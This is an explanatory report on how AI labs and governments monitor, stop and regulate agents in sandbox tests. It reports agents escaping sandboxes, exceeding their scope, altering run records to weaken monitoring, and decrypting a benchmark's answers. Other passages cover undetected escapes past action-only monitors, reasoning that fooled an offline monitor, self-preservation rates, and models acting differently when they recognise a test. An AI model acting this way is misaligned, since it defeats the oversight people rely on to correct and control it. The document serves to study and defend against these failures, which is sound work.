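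Laboratories now run agents at a scale where people can't follow every step. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its models in stages. The first stage uses activation probes, small detectors that examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. They run on every token the model produces. If a probe flags something, the case can go to an AI reviewer, then to an investigative agent and a fuller automated investigation, and finally to a person. The later stages use more computing power and check tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

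Monitoring runs in two stages, with a detector first and a full AI review only for flagged runs, saves computing power. Suppose the detector uses 1% as much computing power as the agent, and a full review uses as much as the agent itself. Reviewing every run would double the computing power needed, but running the detector on every run and reviewing only the 2% it flags would add about 3%.

Those numbers are invented, and real systems can cost more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power its monitored models use, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, if the shop's 400 test tickets cost $1 each to run, monitoring them would add about $80. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overall cost is unclear.

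The shop can start with ordinary programs. One can block a second refund on the same order, and another can end the run if anything tries to connect outside the sandbox. The shop needs an AI reviewer only for questions that are hard to turn into rules, such as whether an email misleads the customer.

### Blocking an action or pausing a run

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their monitoring after the incidents of July 2026, but they intervene at different points.

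| System | What it examines | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal evaluations | Signs that an agent is aggressively probing or escaping its environment, or has unexpected internet access | A classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators | Reasoning, actions and network activity, compared with the scope of the exercise | The monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise |
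| OpenAI's research monitoring, August 2026 | Internal activity, then actions, reasoning and the whole run | OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and they should pause the activity if they can't clear it in another 30 |
| OpenAI's research monitoring, November 2026 | All use of its frontier models in research | If a model reaches the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the work automatically |

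Pausing a run within an hour of the first clear sign of an attack may be fast enough in some cases. It could have prevented much of the damage in Anthropic's seven runs, which each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. But an hour is far too slow to stop a refund that takes 1.3 seconds. The monitor has to check irreversible actions before they happen, as Anthropic's classifier does.

Checking actions one at a time has a weakness too, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something harmful. OpenAI built another monitor that reviews an agent's whole run so far for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue after a false alarm. Pausing suits ordinary work better than ending the task, which could lose the user hours of progress if the monitor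 is wrong.

Anthropic asks outside evaluators to give the scope of the exercise to the monitor, which can be an AI model or a set of rules. Without the scope, the monitor may not be able to distinguish an attack on the fictional target from an attack on a real company, because the commands can be identical.

The UK's AISI now monitors its tests in real time. Network monitoring revealed AISI's own incident, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the agent's intentions. A team at AISI also attacks AI companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses.

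### A stop that doesn't depend on the agent

In OpenAI's September escape, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a person began to investigate three minutes after the monitoring system caught this, but the run still went on for more than two hours.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for stopping models, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system operates in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the test forgot to include a way to stop it, or if the agent doesn't cooperate.

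The 35-second delay comes from a stored copy of the permission to run, which takes time to expire. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the run, so a fast switch doesn't help much if on-call staff spend an hour discussing whether to use it.

Control Room also stops the models if Control Room itself fails, a design engineers call "fail-closed". Otherwise, the agents would carry on unsupervised whenever the monitoring crashed, which would be a poor default given that agents have already crashed a shared server by overloading it. But with this design, a fault in the stop system can interrupt a lot of legitimate research.

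Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. If an agent has launched a program that sends a request every minute, the program may keep running after the model stops. So the tester also has to freeze the sandbox and cut its network connections. Freezing the sandbox is usually better than deleting it, because investigators may need its files and memory contents.

A reasonable way to stop the shop's agent would be for the harness to block all further tool calls and then freeze the containers. In live service, the shop would also revoke the agent's payment key. Someone should try the stop during a test, preferably while a payment is stalling, to check that no refund goes out afterward.

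### A thousand false alarms

A monitor can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 tests and the agent tries to break out in ten of them. The first detector catches 90% of the real attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. An AI reviewer then examines the flagged runs, keeping 95% of the real attempts and clearing 98% of the false alarms. About nine real attempts and 20 false alarms remain.

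| Stage | Real attempts | Harmless runs | Share that are real | Time for a person to review all of them, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% | About 50,000 hours |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | About 500 hours |
| Still flagged after the AI review | 8.6 on average | About 20 | 30% | About 14 hours |

If the detector paged people directly, more than 99% of alerts would be false, and the staff would probably start dismissing them by habit. After the AI review, almost one alert in three is real, and a small team can investigate all of them. However, the two stages together miss about one and a half of the ten real attempts. The laboratory can miss fewer by making the first detector more sensitive and letting the AI reviewer clear the extra false alarms.

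The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges the attempts that reach it as accurately as it would judge any others. If both stages rely on the same misleading evidence, adding the second stage may help less than the table shows.

Real base rates can be much lower. The first stage of Anthropic's widest search raised about 2.3 million flags for each known incident. That stage was bound to flag many harmless runs, but no company could have paged a person for each flag.

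Reviewers can miss real warnings among the false ones. Anthropic found that automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments, but its reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's staff had similarly decided that the June 27 alert didn't require stopping the run.

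Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely in long runs. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, independently each time, it will interrupt about 4% of shop tickets that take 40 tool calls and about 63% of runs that take 1,000 calls. If every flag ends the task, the laboratory loses most of its long runs and may underestimate what the model can do when it has time. The laboratory should report how many runs its monitor ended and have somebody check whether those flags were correct.

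### Why written reasoning helps

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

An agent's actions alone often don't show its intent. An agent that opens a file of passwords may be setting up a server or preparing to steal from it, and its written reasoning may show which. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Longer reasoning also made the models easier to monitor.

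*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which limits how many consecutive steps of computation a model can do before it produces the next token. To reason for longer, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division on paper. So if a harmful plan requires long reasoning, at least part of that reasoning should appear in text that a monitor can read.

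This argument applies only to plans too hard for the model to work out without writing. It also doesn't guarantee that what the model writes is honest. Korbak and colleagues describe reading the reasoning as an imperfect method that developers should use alongside others, and warn that it may be fragile.

In the incidents of 2026, many of OpenAI's agents wrote that their attack was out of scope. OpenAI later calculated that it could have caught them a day earlier by monitoring that text.

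### What monitors are losing sight of

In May 2026, the UK institute AISI warned that oversight could degrade as models improved. Its report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, was based partly on 25 interviews with experts. By December, test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

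One of those properties is how much a model needs to write. The institute gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This suggests that considerably fewer plans are now too hard for a model to work out without writing anything down, though skill at competition mathematics may not carry over fully to planning an attack.

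Models may gain the ability to reason without writing mainly from pretraining, the first and most general phase of training. If so, developers can't easily avoid the problem by changing later phases, and the ability will probably keep growing as models improve.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Earlier research by OpenAI found that larger models could do this more easily, but that the ability fell as models reasoned for longer. It concluded that this was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. The UK institute now finds that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave the models explicit instructions to omit something in every test, so its results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

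In a third experiment, the institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

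Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the 45% figure excludes those runs. About 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result is therefore a warning about weak sandboxes watched by a monitor that checks only actions. A well-built sandbox with several sources of evidence should do better.

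凤凰网科技 also reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its earlier models, and that OpenAI reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their runs and weaken monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

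AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says developers can't yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended, so they need monitors to catch what training has missed.

### Penalties can hide the evidence

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts during training, and the penalty mistakenly also covers its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or just by not mentioning them.

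As a hypothetical example, the model might take 100 shortcuts before the penalty and mention 90 of them, then take 60 afterwards and mention 36. A monitor that relies on these admissions would then miss 24 shortcuts instead of 10, or 40% instead of 10%. A developer who looked only at the number of shortcuts the model mentioned, which fell by 60%, might wrongly conclude that it had become more honest.

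In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and added technical measures to reduce the risk. When it later built a live classifier for its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A monitor that affects training rewards can teach the model to hide what the monitor looks for, a risk that doesn't arise in a one-off evaluation because the monitor doesn't change the model.

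The same caution applies to a developer who tests, adjusts and retests an agent. If the shop changes the agent's instructions until its reasoning no longer looks suspicious, the agent may still behave the same way. The shop should instead count duplicate refunds and wrongly opened orders, which the mock payment service and the database record independently of the agent's reasoning.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers measure monitorability and consider it when making decisions about training and deployment. This seems sensible even if monitorability keeps declining, because readable reasoning is easy to collect and an agent's statement that it intends to break a rule may be the only warning before it acts.

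An agent's written reasoning deserves less weight when it is reassuring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. That may reduce the problem, but a monitor still needs evidence beyond the agent's own account.

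### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three incidents it had reported in July and found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Its new offline monitors, which read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, caught two of the incidents. They would have missed the worst one in terms of alignment, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package.

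Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. This biased reasoning misled the offline monitor as well, so the monitor concluded that the model's actions weren't causing real harm.

The two kinds of monitor had different tasks, which may explain the results. A live monitor can detect unexpected internet access from the connection itself. An offline monitor checking for recklessness has to judge whether the harm is real, and the agent's reasoning already includes an answer that could sway the monitor. Anthropic is trying to make its offline monitors more robust to this. Other testers could have a second reviewer judge the actions and network records without reading the agent's reasoning, then send disagreements to a person.

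Replays make monitors look better than they are, because the monitors' designers already know what happened. Besides replays, OpenAI tests its monitoring with simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. The shop could do a small version of this by having a colleague prepare 20 faulty runs without telling the monitor's author what is in them. The faults might include a duplicate refund, an order that belongs to someone else, and an agent that argues a rule doesn't apply. For each run, the colleague would then record whether the monitor detected the fault, how long it took to stop the run, and whether any money had already left the mock account.

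## What do governments and standards bodies require?

As of December 2026, nearly everything governments have published specifically about sandbox tests of AI agents is voluntary. The most important binding rules are in the EU's AI Act, which mostly covers products on the market rather than the tests done before their release.

### Australia's guidance on test environments

*Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, 2026, deals with the subject most directly. It covers tests of a model's hacking ability and tests of agents that an organisation wants to use in cyber defence. It focuses on riskier tests, where the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where the tester has lowered the model's safeguards. It is mainly for senior leaders, because they authorise such tests and are accountable for the risk.

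Its first key action is threat modelling, which means working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The shop's developer could do this for the refund agent in an afternoon. The email tool could send one customer's details to another, the order tool could open a stranger's records, and the refund tool's code could reach the real payment company. For each threat, the developer would note which control prevents it and which record would reveal it. The exercise also shows which permissions the agent doesn't need.

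Under the guidance, organisations should also limit permissions, use credentials they can revoke quickly, monitor the tests and make sure people can intervene. Operators must be able to isolate systems or stop a test, and should try the emergency shutdown before they need it. The automatic shutdown failed in OpenAI's September escape, which is a good reason to test shutdowns in advance.

The warning against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards applies especially to these tests, because testers often switch some safeguards off and many agents in 2026 knowingly exceeded their scope.

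The guidance doesn't cover agents in live service. The Australian agency and its partners published joint guidance for those agents in May 2026. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the joint guidance recommends starting with low-risk tasks and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature. In separate advice dated July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". That is sensible, but it doesn't give the shop a threshold for increasing autonomy.

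In the September 2026 changes to its Information Security Manual, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends more concretely that each application have its own credentials and never share them between testing and production. This would prevent the shop's most likely accident, which is a live payment password ending up in the sandbox. Organisations must follow the manual only where a law or an official direction requires it.

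### The US practices of October 2026

Three American agencies responded to the summer's incidents by publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They were NIST, the US standards institute; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cyber security. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the government's new term for advanced AI, and the document applies it to existing agents.

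The ten practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. But an NSA press release (2026) urges every organisation that uses SI to adopt them.

The definitions may be the most useful part. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no one outside is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. OpenAI's alert of June 27, which staff dismissed, would have counted as at least a near-miss.

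"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. If the refund agent uses the password planted in an old order note, the shop may have a control incident. If the agent obeys an instruction that a fraudster hid in a complaint, the shop has a security problem but, under this definition, no control incident. A developer who counts only control incidents would therefore miss some of the problems the 400 test tickets are meant to find.

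Several of the technical controls match failures that had just happened:

- Testers should use single-use infrastructure where possible and restrict communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's agents had left one another messages on a shared server.
- They should look for places where an agent could leave something behind for later. Agents in the UK institute's tests found accounts that earlier agents had set up.
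- Any necessary network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible.
- Testers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.
- Organisations should create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did.

NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend having both people and AI systems test the controls, but using AI only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. This restriction makes sense because a laboratory that asks its best model to attack its own sandbox is running another dangerous test.

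The guidance also cautions against relying on AI alone to monitor test models. This advice will be hard to follow at scale. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because of the volume of data. A company could have people review the runs that the AI flags and a random sample of the rest, with fixed technical limits as a backstop. Executives should also take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff brief them on the risks.

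Evidence collection and retention is one of the ten practices, but the details are still developing. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work, along with an update to NIST's general cyber incident response guide.

The NIST centre that co-wrote the practices was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026, NIST issued a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, and in February the centre, still under its old name, launched an initiative on agent standards. Neither legally requires anyone to test agents in a sandbox. Binding US rules have come from states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and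 report critical safety incidents.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A developer who tests an agent on invented customers in a closed sandbox is therefore mostly outside the Act, but may be covered by it when testing on real people. Other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, apply in both cases.

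The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and the category includes AI that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. A shop's refund agent for broken lamps probably isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop adapted it to rank applicants for a warehouse job.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Remote biometric identification systems are the only ones for which the Act lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Developers of other high-risk systems could keep very different logs and each have a reasonable case that they comply.

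Providers, who supply the system, and deployers, who use it, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the purpose requires it. Six months can be too short, because a fault in a live system could stay hidden for seven months, as Anthropic's fourth test incident did. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a company that wants to keep traces for two years must have a reason or remove the personal details.

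Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as when a clerk confirms two hundred refunds by reflex. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, so a developer who settles on 95% after seeing the results hasn't complied.

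The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Negotiators then agreed on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These later dates appear to be in force, but a company with a hiring agent should confirm them in the current legal text, since the original deadline for hiring was 16 months earlier.

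### Trials with real people

One of the Act's two supervised routes for trying out a system before release is the regulatory sandbox, where a national authority agrees on a plan with the developer, gives guidance and writes an exit report. A developer who follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others. The original deadline for every member state to have a sandbox was also August 2, 2026, and the negotiations over the delay covered it too.

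An exit report can help a developer show compliance, but Singh and colleagues caution that it isn't a technical validation. If the authority approves a trial of the hiring agent and nobody records the agent's tool calls, the paperwork can be complete without showing how the agent ranked applicants.

The other route is a real-world test outside a regulatory sandbox. The developer generally needs an approved plan, informed consent from the people involved and qualified staff to oversee the test. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which would be easy for a ranking that a recruiter can discard but hard for an agent that sends rejection letters as it works.

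### General-purpose models

Since August 2, 2025, the companies behind the most capable models have had separate duties. They must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and they must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories submit a report to the EU's AI Office explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They also agree to deadlines for a first incident report, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They keep records of incidents for at least five years.

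These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so they would not have shortened the main delay in Anthropic's cases, where the company took months to notice. Only a duty to monitor tests or search old records would address that delay.

### Singapore and the international standards

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers organisations that build or deploy agents. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and autonomy from the start, and requiring human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends testing before deployment whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and calls its tools correctly. Such tests would catch a refund agent that pays the right customer but does so before checking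 their identity. After testing, the framework recommends releasing the agent gradually and continuing to monitor it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a scientific report, not official policy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew it up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability, validated deployment and interruptibility. It finds that some of the practices behind these principles are fairly mature, but those for systems of many agents are still being researched. A regulator could therefore write a reasonably firm rule on permissions today, but probably not one on how large numbers of cooperating agents should behave.

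The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, and companies can get certified against it. It requires event logs at least while the system is in use but lets the organisation choose whether to keep them at other stages, so a certified company could in principle keep no event logs of its sandbox tests. A separate standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025, when national standards bodies received it for comment. Until a final version is in force, a contract that only demands "ISO-compliant logs" leaves much unspecified.

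### How they compare

| Instrument | Isolation | Contents of logs | Retention | Live oversight | Evidence before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian test guidance (voluntary) | Contained environment, limited permissions, short-lived credentials | No list of fields in its key actions | No period in its key actions | Monitoring, human oversight, tested shutdown | Concerns the safety of tests, not release |
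| US key practices (voluntary) | Single-use infrastructure, permitted destinations only | Evidence collection, with details still developing | Asks organisations to retain evidence | Validated monitors and rapid shutdown | Tests of the controls, outside auditors |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law) | No specific design for a sandbox | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | People able to override and stop | Tests against thresholds set in advance |
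| EU code for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Mainly protection of the model itself | Records of evaluations and incidents | Five years or more for incidents | Mostly monitoring after release | A report justifying the release |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Limits on tools and access | Logs for monitoring, no fixed list | No fixed period | Human approval at checkpoints | Tests of tasks, policy and tool calls |
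| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Left to the organisation | Event logs, at least in use | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation |

The guidance written after the incidents is firmest on isolation and shutdown. The EU is firmer on record retention and evidence before release, but its rules weren't written for hacking tests. A laboratory could follow the American practices closely and still not know whether its logs would satisfy a European regulator.

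### What is missing

None of these instruments appears to specify the minimum records to keep at each level of autonomy. The EU's duties depend mainly on what the system is used for, so a hiring agent that recommends candidates to a recruiter can have the same logging duty as one that rejects candidates on its own. Yet the two need different records. When the agent only recommends, an investigator needs to know what the recruiter saw before agreeing and how long they looked at it. When the agent rejects candidates on its own, no person checks the decision beforehand, so the investigator needs the agent's inputs, every tool call and any point at which the monitor could have stopped it.

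The minimum trace would also have to depend on the agent's permissions. An agent that does arithmetic unsupervised needs a less detailed record than one that can delete a database, even if the second agent asks before most actions.

The rules also contain little about how closely a sandbox must resemble real use. Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox by eight components, including its boundary, monitors, means of intervention and model of the environment. Governments have recently concentrated on the boundary, monitors and interventions, which is understandable after a summer of break-ins. But even a perfectly contained sandbox can lead the shop to remove approvals too early if its payment service is unrealistic.

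### Fixed rules or flexible ones?

The case for binding rules is that developers often don't use known precautions. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For example, a script that tried to reach an ordinary website before each batch would probably have found Anthropic's open connection, and this check will stay useful however models change. A common rule would also protect careful developers from competitors who save money by skipping such precautions.

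Opponents can point out that the details go out of date quickly. A 2025 rule that relied mainly on reading an agent's written reasoning would already offer less protection, because newer models can do more without writing anything down. NIST, NSA and CISA also expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out their practices. Strict methods are also a poor fit for some testers. Requiring a separate virtual machine for every agent makes sense in a hacking test, but would mostly add cost when testing the refund agent.

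Legislators could avoid much of this by specifying the required result rather than the method. For example, they could require a tester to reconstruct every tool call and outside connection from the records, and to show that the stop mechanism worked in a recent trial. Neither requirement depends on a particular kind of container or log format.

Compliance with rules like these is harder to check, though. An official can confirm in minutes that a company uses virtual machines, but needs expertise and access to judge whether a trace is complete. The American guidance recommends independent external auditors, but it isn't obvious who they would be. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a small group of organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, when established incident-response firms could also do the work. Those firms know how to investigate a break-in,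 but most probably have less practice working out why an agent attempted one.

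## Do agents behave differently when they recognise a test?

Some agents do, at least in some tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether or not it mentions this. This awareness is a problem for sandbox testing. The shop, for example, can't safely remove approvals if its agent checked customers' identities only because it had noticed the test.

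Agents can also mistake a real situation for a test. In several of the 2026 incidents, models attacked real companies or people while writing that the targets were part of a simulation.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish two beliefs that can distort a test. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may hold back if it thinks the testers are checking its conduct.

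### What gives a test away

Sometimes an agent can recognise a test from implausible details in the scenario. Ordinary order records rarely contain a manager's password, and simulated customers, which are usually language models, can sound like them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The article also reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

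Agents also look for technical clues. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models searching for files such as "grader.py". Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. In that case, recognising the test made the agent cheat, so we can't assume awareness always improves behaviour.

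The clues can also mislead. Anthropic's internal research model had reached the real internet, but it used about 50,000 tokens considering whether that internet was fake. It treated a reply that arrived in 0.155 seconds as a sign of a fake, on the grounds that a real round trip should have been slower.

Some safety measures make a test easier to recognise. If every invented customer has an email address ending in ".test", the shop's agent can tell that the customers aren't real. The shop could instead buy a few ordinary-looking domains for these addresses, so that any message that leaks out still goes to the shop.

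### Three ways to measure recognition

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with an early systematic study of how models distinguish tests from deployment. It also cites a 2025 finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of an alignment test. Researchers have since used three main methods to study this.

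The simplest way to measure whether models recognise a test is to count how often they voice suspicion in their written reasoning. Hobbhahn gives rates of 1–2% for Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But a low rate may only mean that a model doesn't mention its suspicion, so the newer model could have noticed less or just written less about it.

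Testers can also ask the model directly whether it thinks it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 voiced less suspicion of being tested than Sonnet 4.5, yet both could tell tests from deployment when asked. In the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted the suspicion, so the share of runs in which the model suspected an alignment test during the task could lie anywhere between 2% and 45%.

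The third method examines the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple probe on each of six models to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer, every probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This shows that information distinguishing the two sets of prompts is present inside the models, but not that the models use it. The probes might also be detecting a difference in style between the two sets.

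### Does recognition change behaviour?

To find out whether recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour, researchers have to vary either the clues that it is a test or the agent's recognition of it, and keep the rest of the task the same. The results vary by model and by the purpose the model infers for the test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling the agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference to the results. Telling them what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. One possible explanation is that an agent treats a restriction as a puzzle to solve if it thinks the test measures persistence, but stops if it thinks the test measures caution.

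Other researchers alter the model's internal activity, a technique called steering. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B cut its measured rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing that awareness barely changed the rate, perhaps because the model initially showed few signs of it. Hobbhahn reports a stronger pattern in other models, where covert harmful behaviour increased when awareness was removed and decreased when it was added.

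The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to produce a particular marker when it detects a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A model may therefore still recognise a test when the prompt says "you are now live".

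Even a clear effect doesn't show why an agent behaves differently in tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that happens to be sensitive to features of tests from one that behaves well in tests so that it can pursue something else later. Nobody can tell the two apart from their behaviour within the test. A less sinister possibility is that some models are just giving researchers what they seem to expect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening features linked to flattery raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. In each case, the test doesn't predict what the shop's agent will do with real customers.

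### The Mythos 5.2 results

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 looked much safer on one important measure. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

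But Mythos 5.2 is also unusually likely to suspect a test. In tests by AISI, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These weren't the scenarios behind the 3.1% figure, so we can't combine the two numbers directly. Still, if the model were suspicious in 96% of 300 runs, a tester who wanted to look only at unsuspecting runs would have about 12. If it misbehaved in 20% of such runs, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 12.

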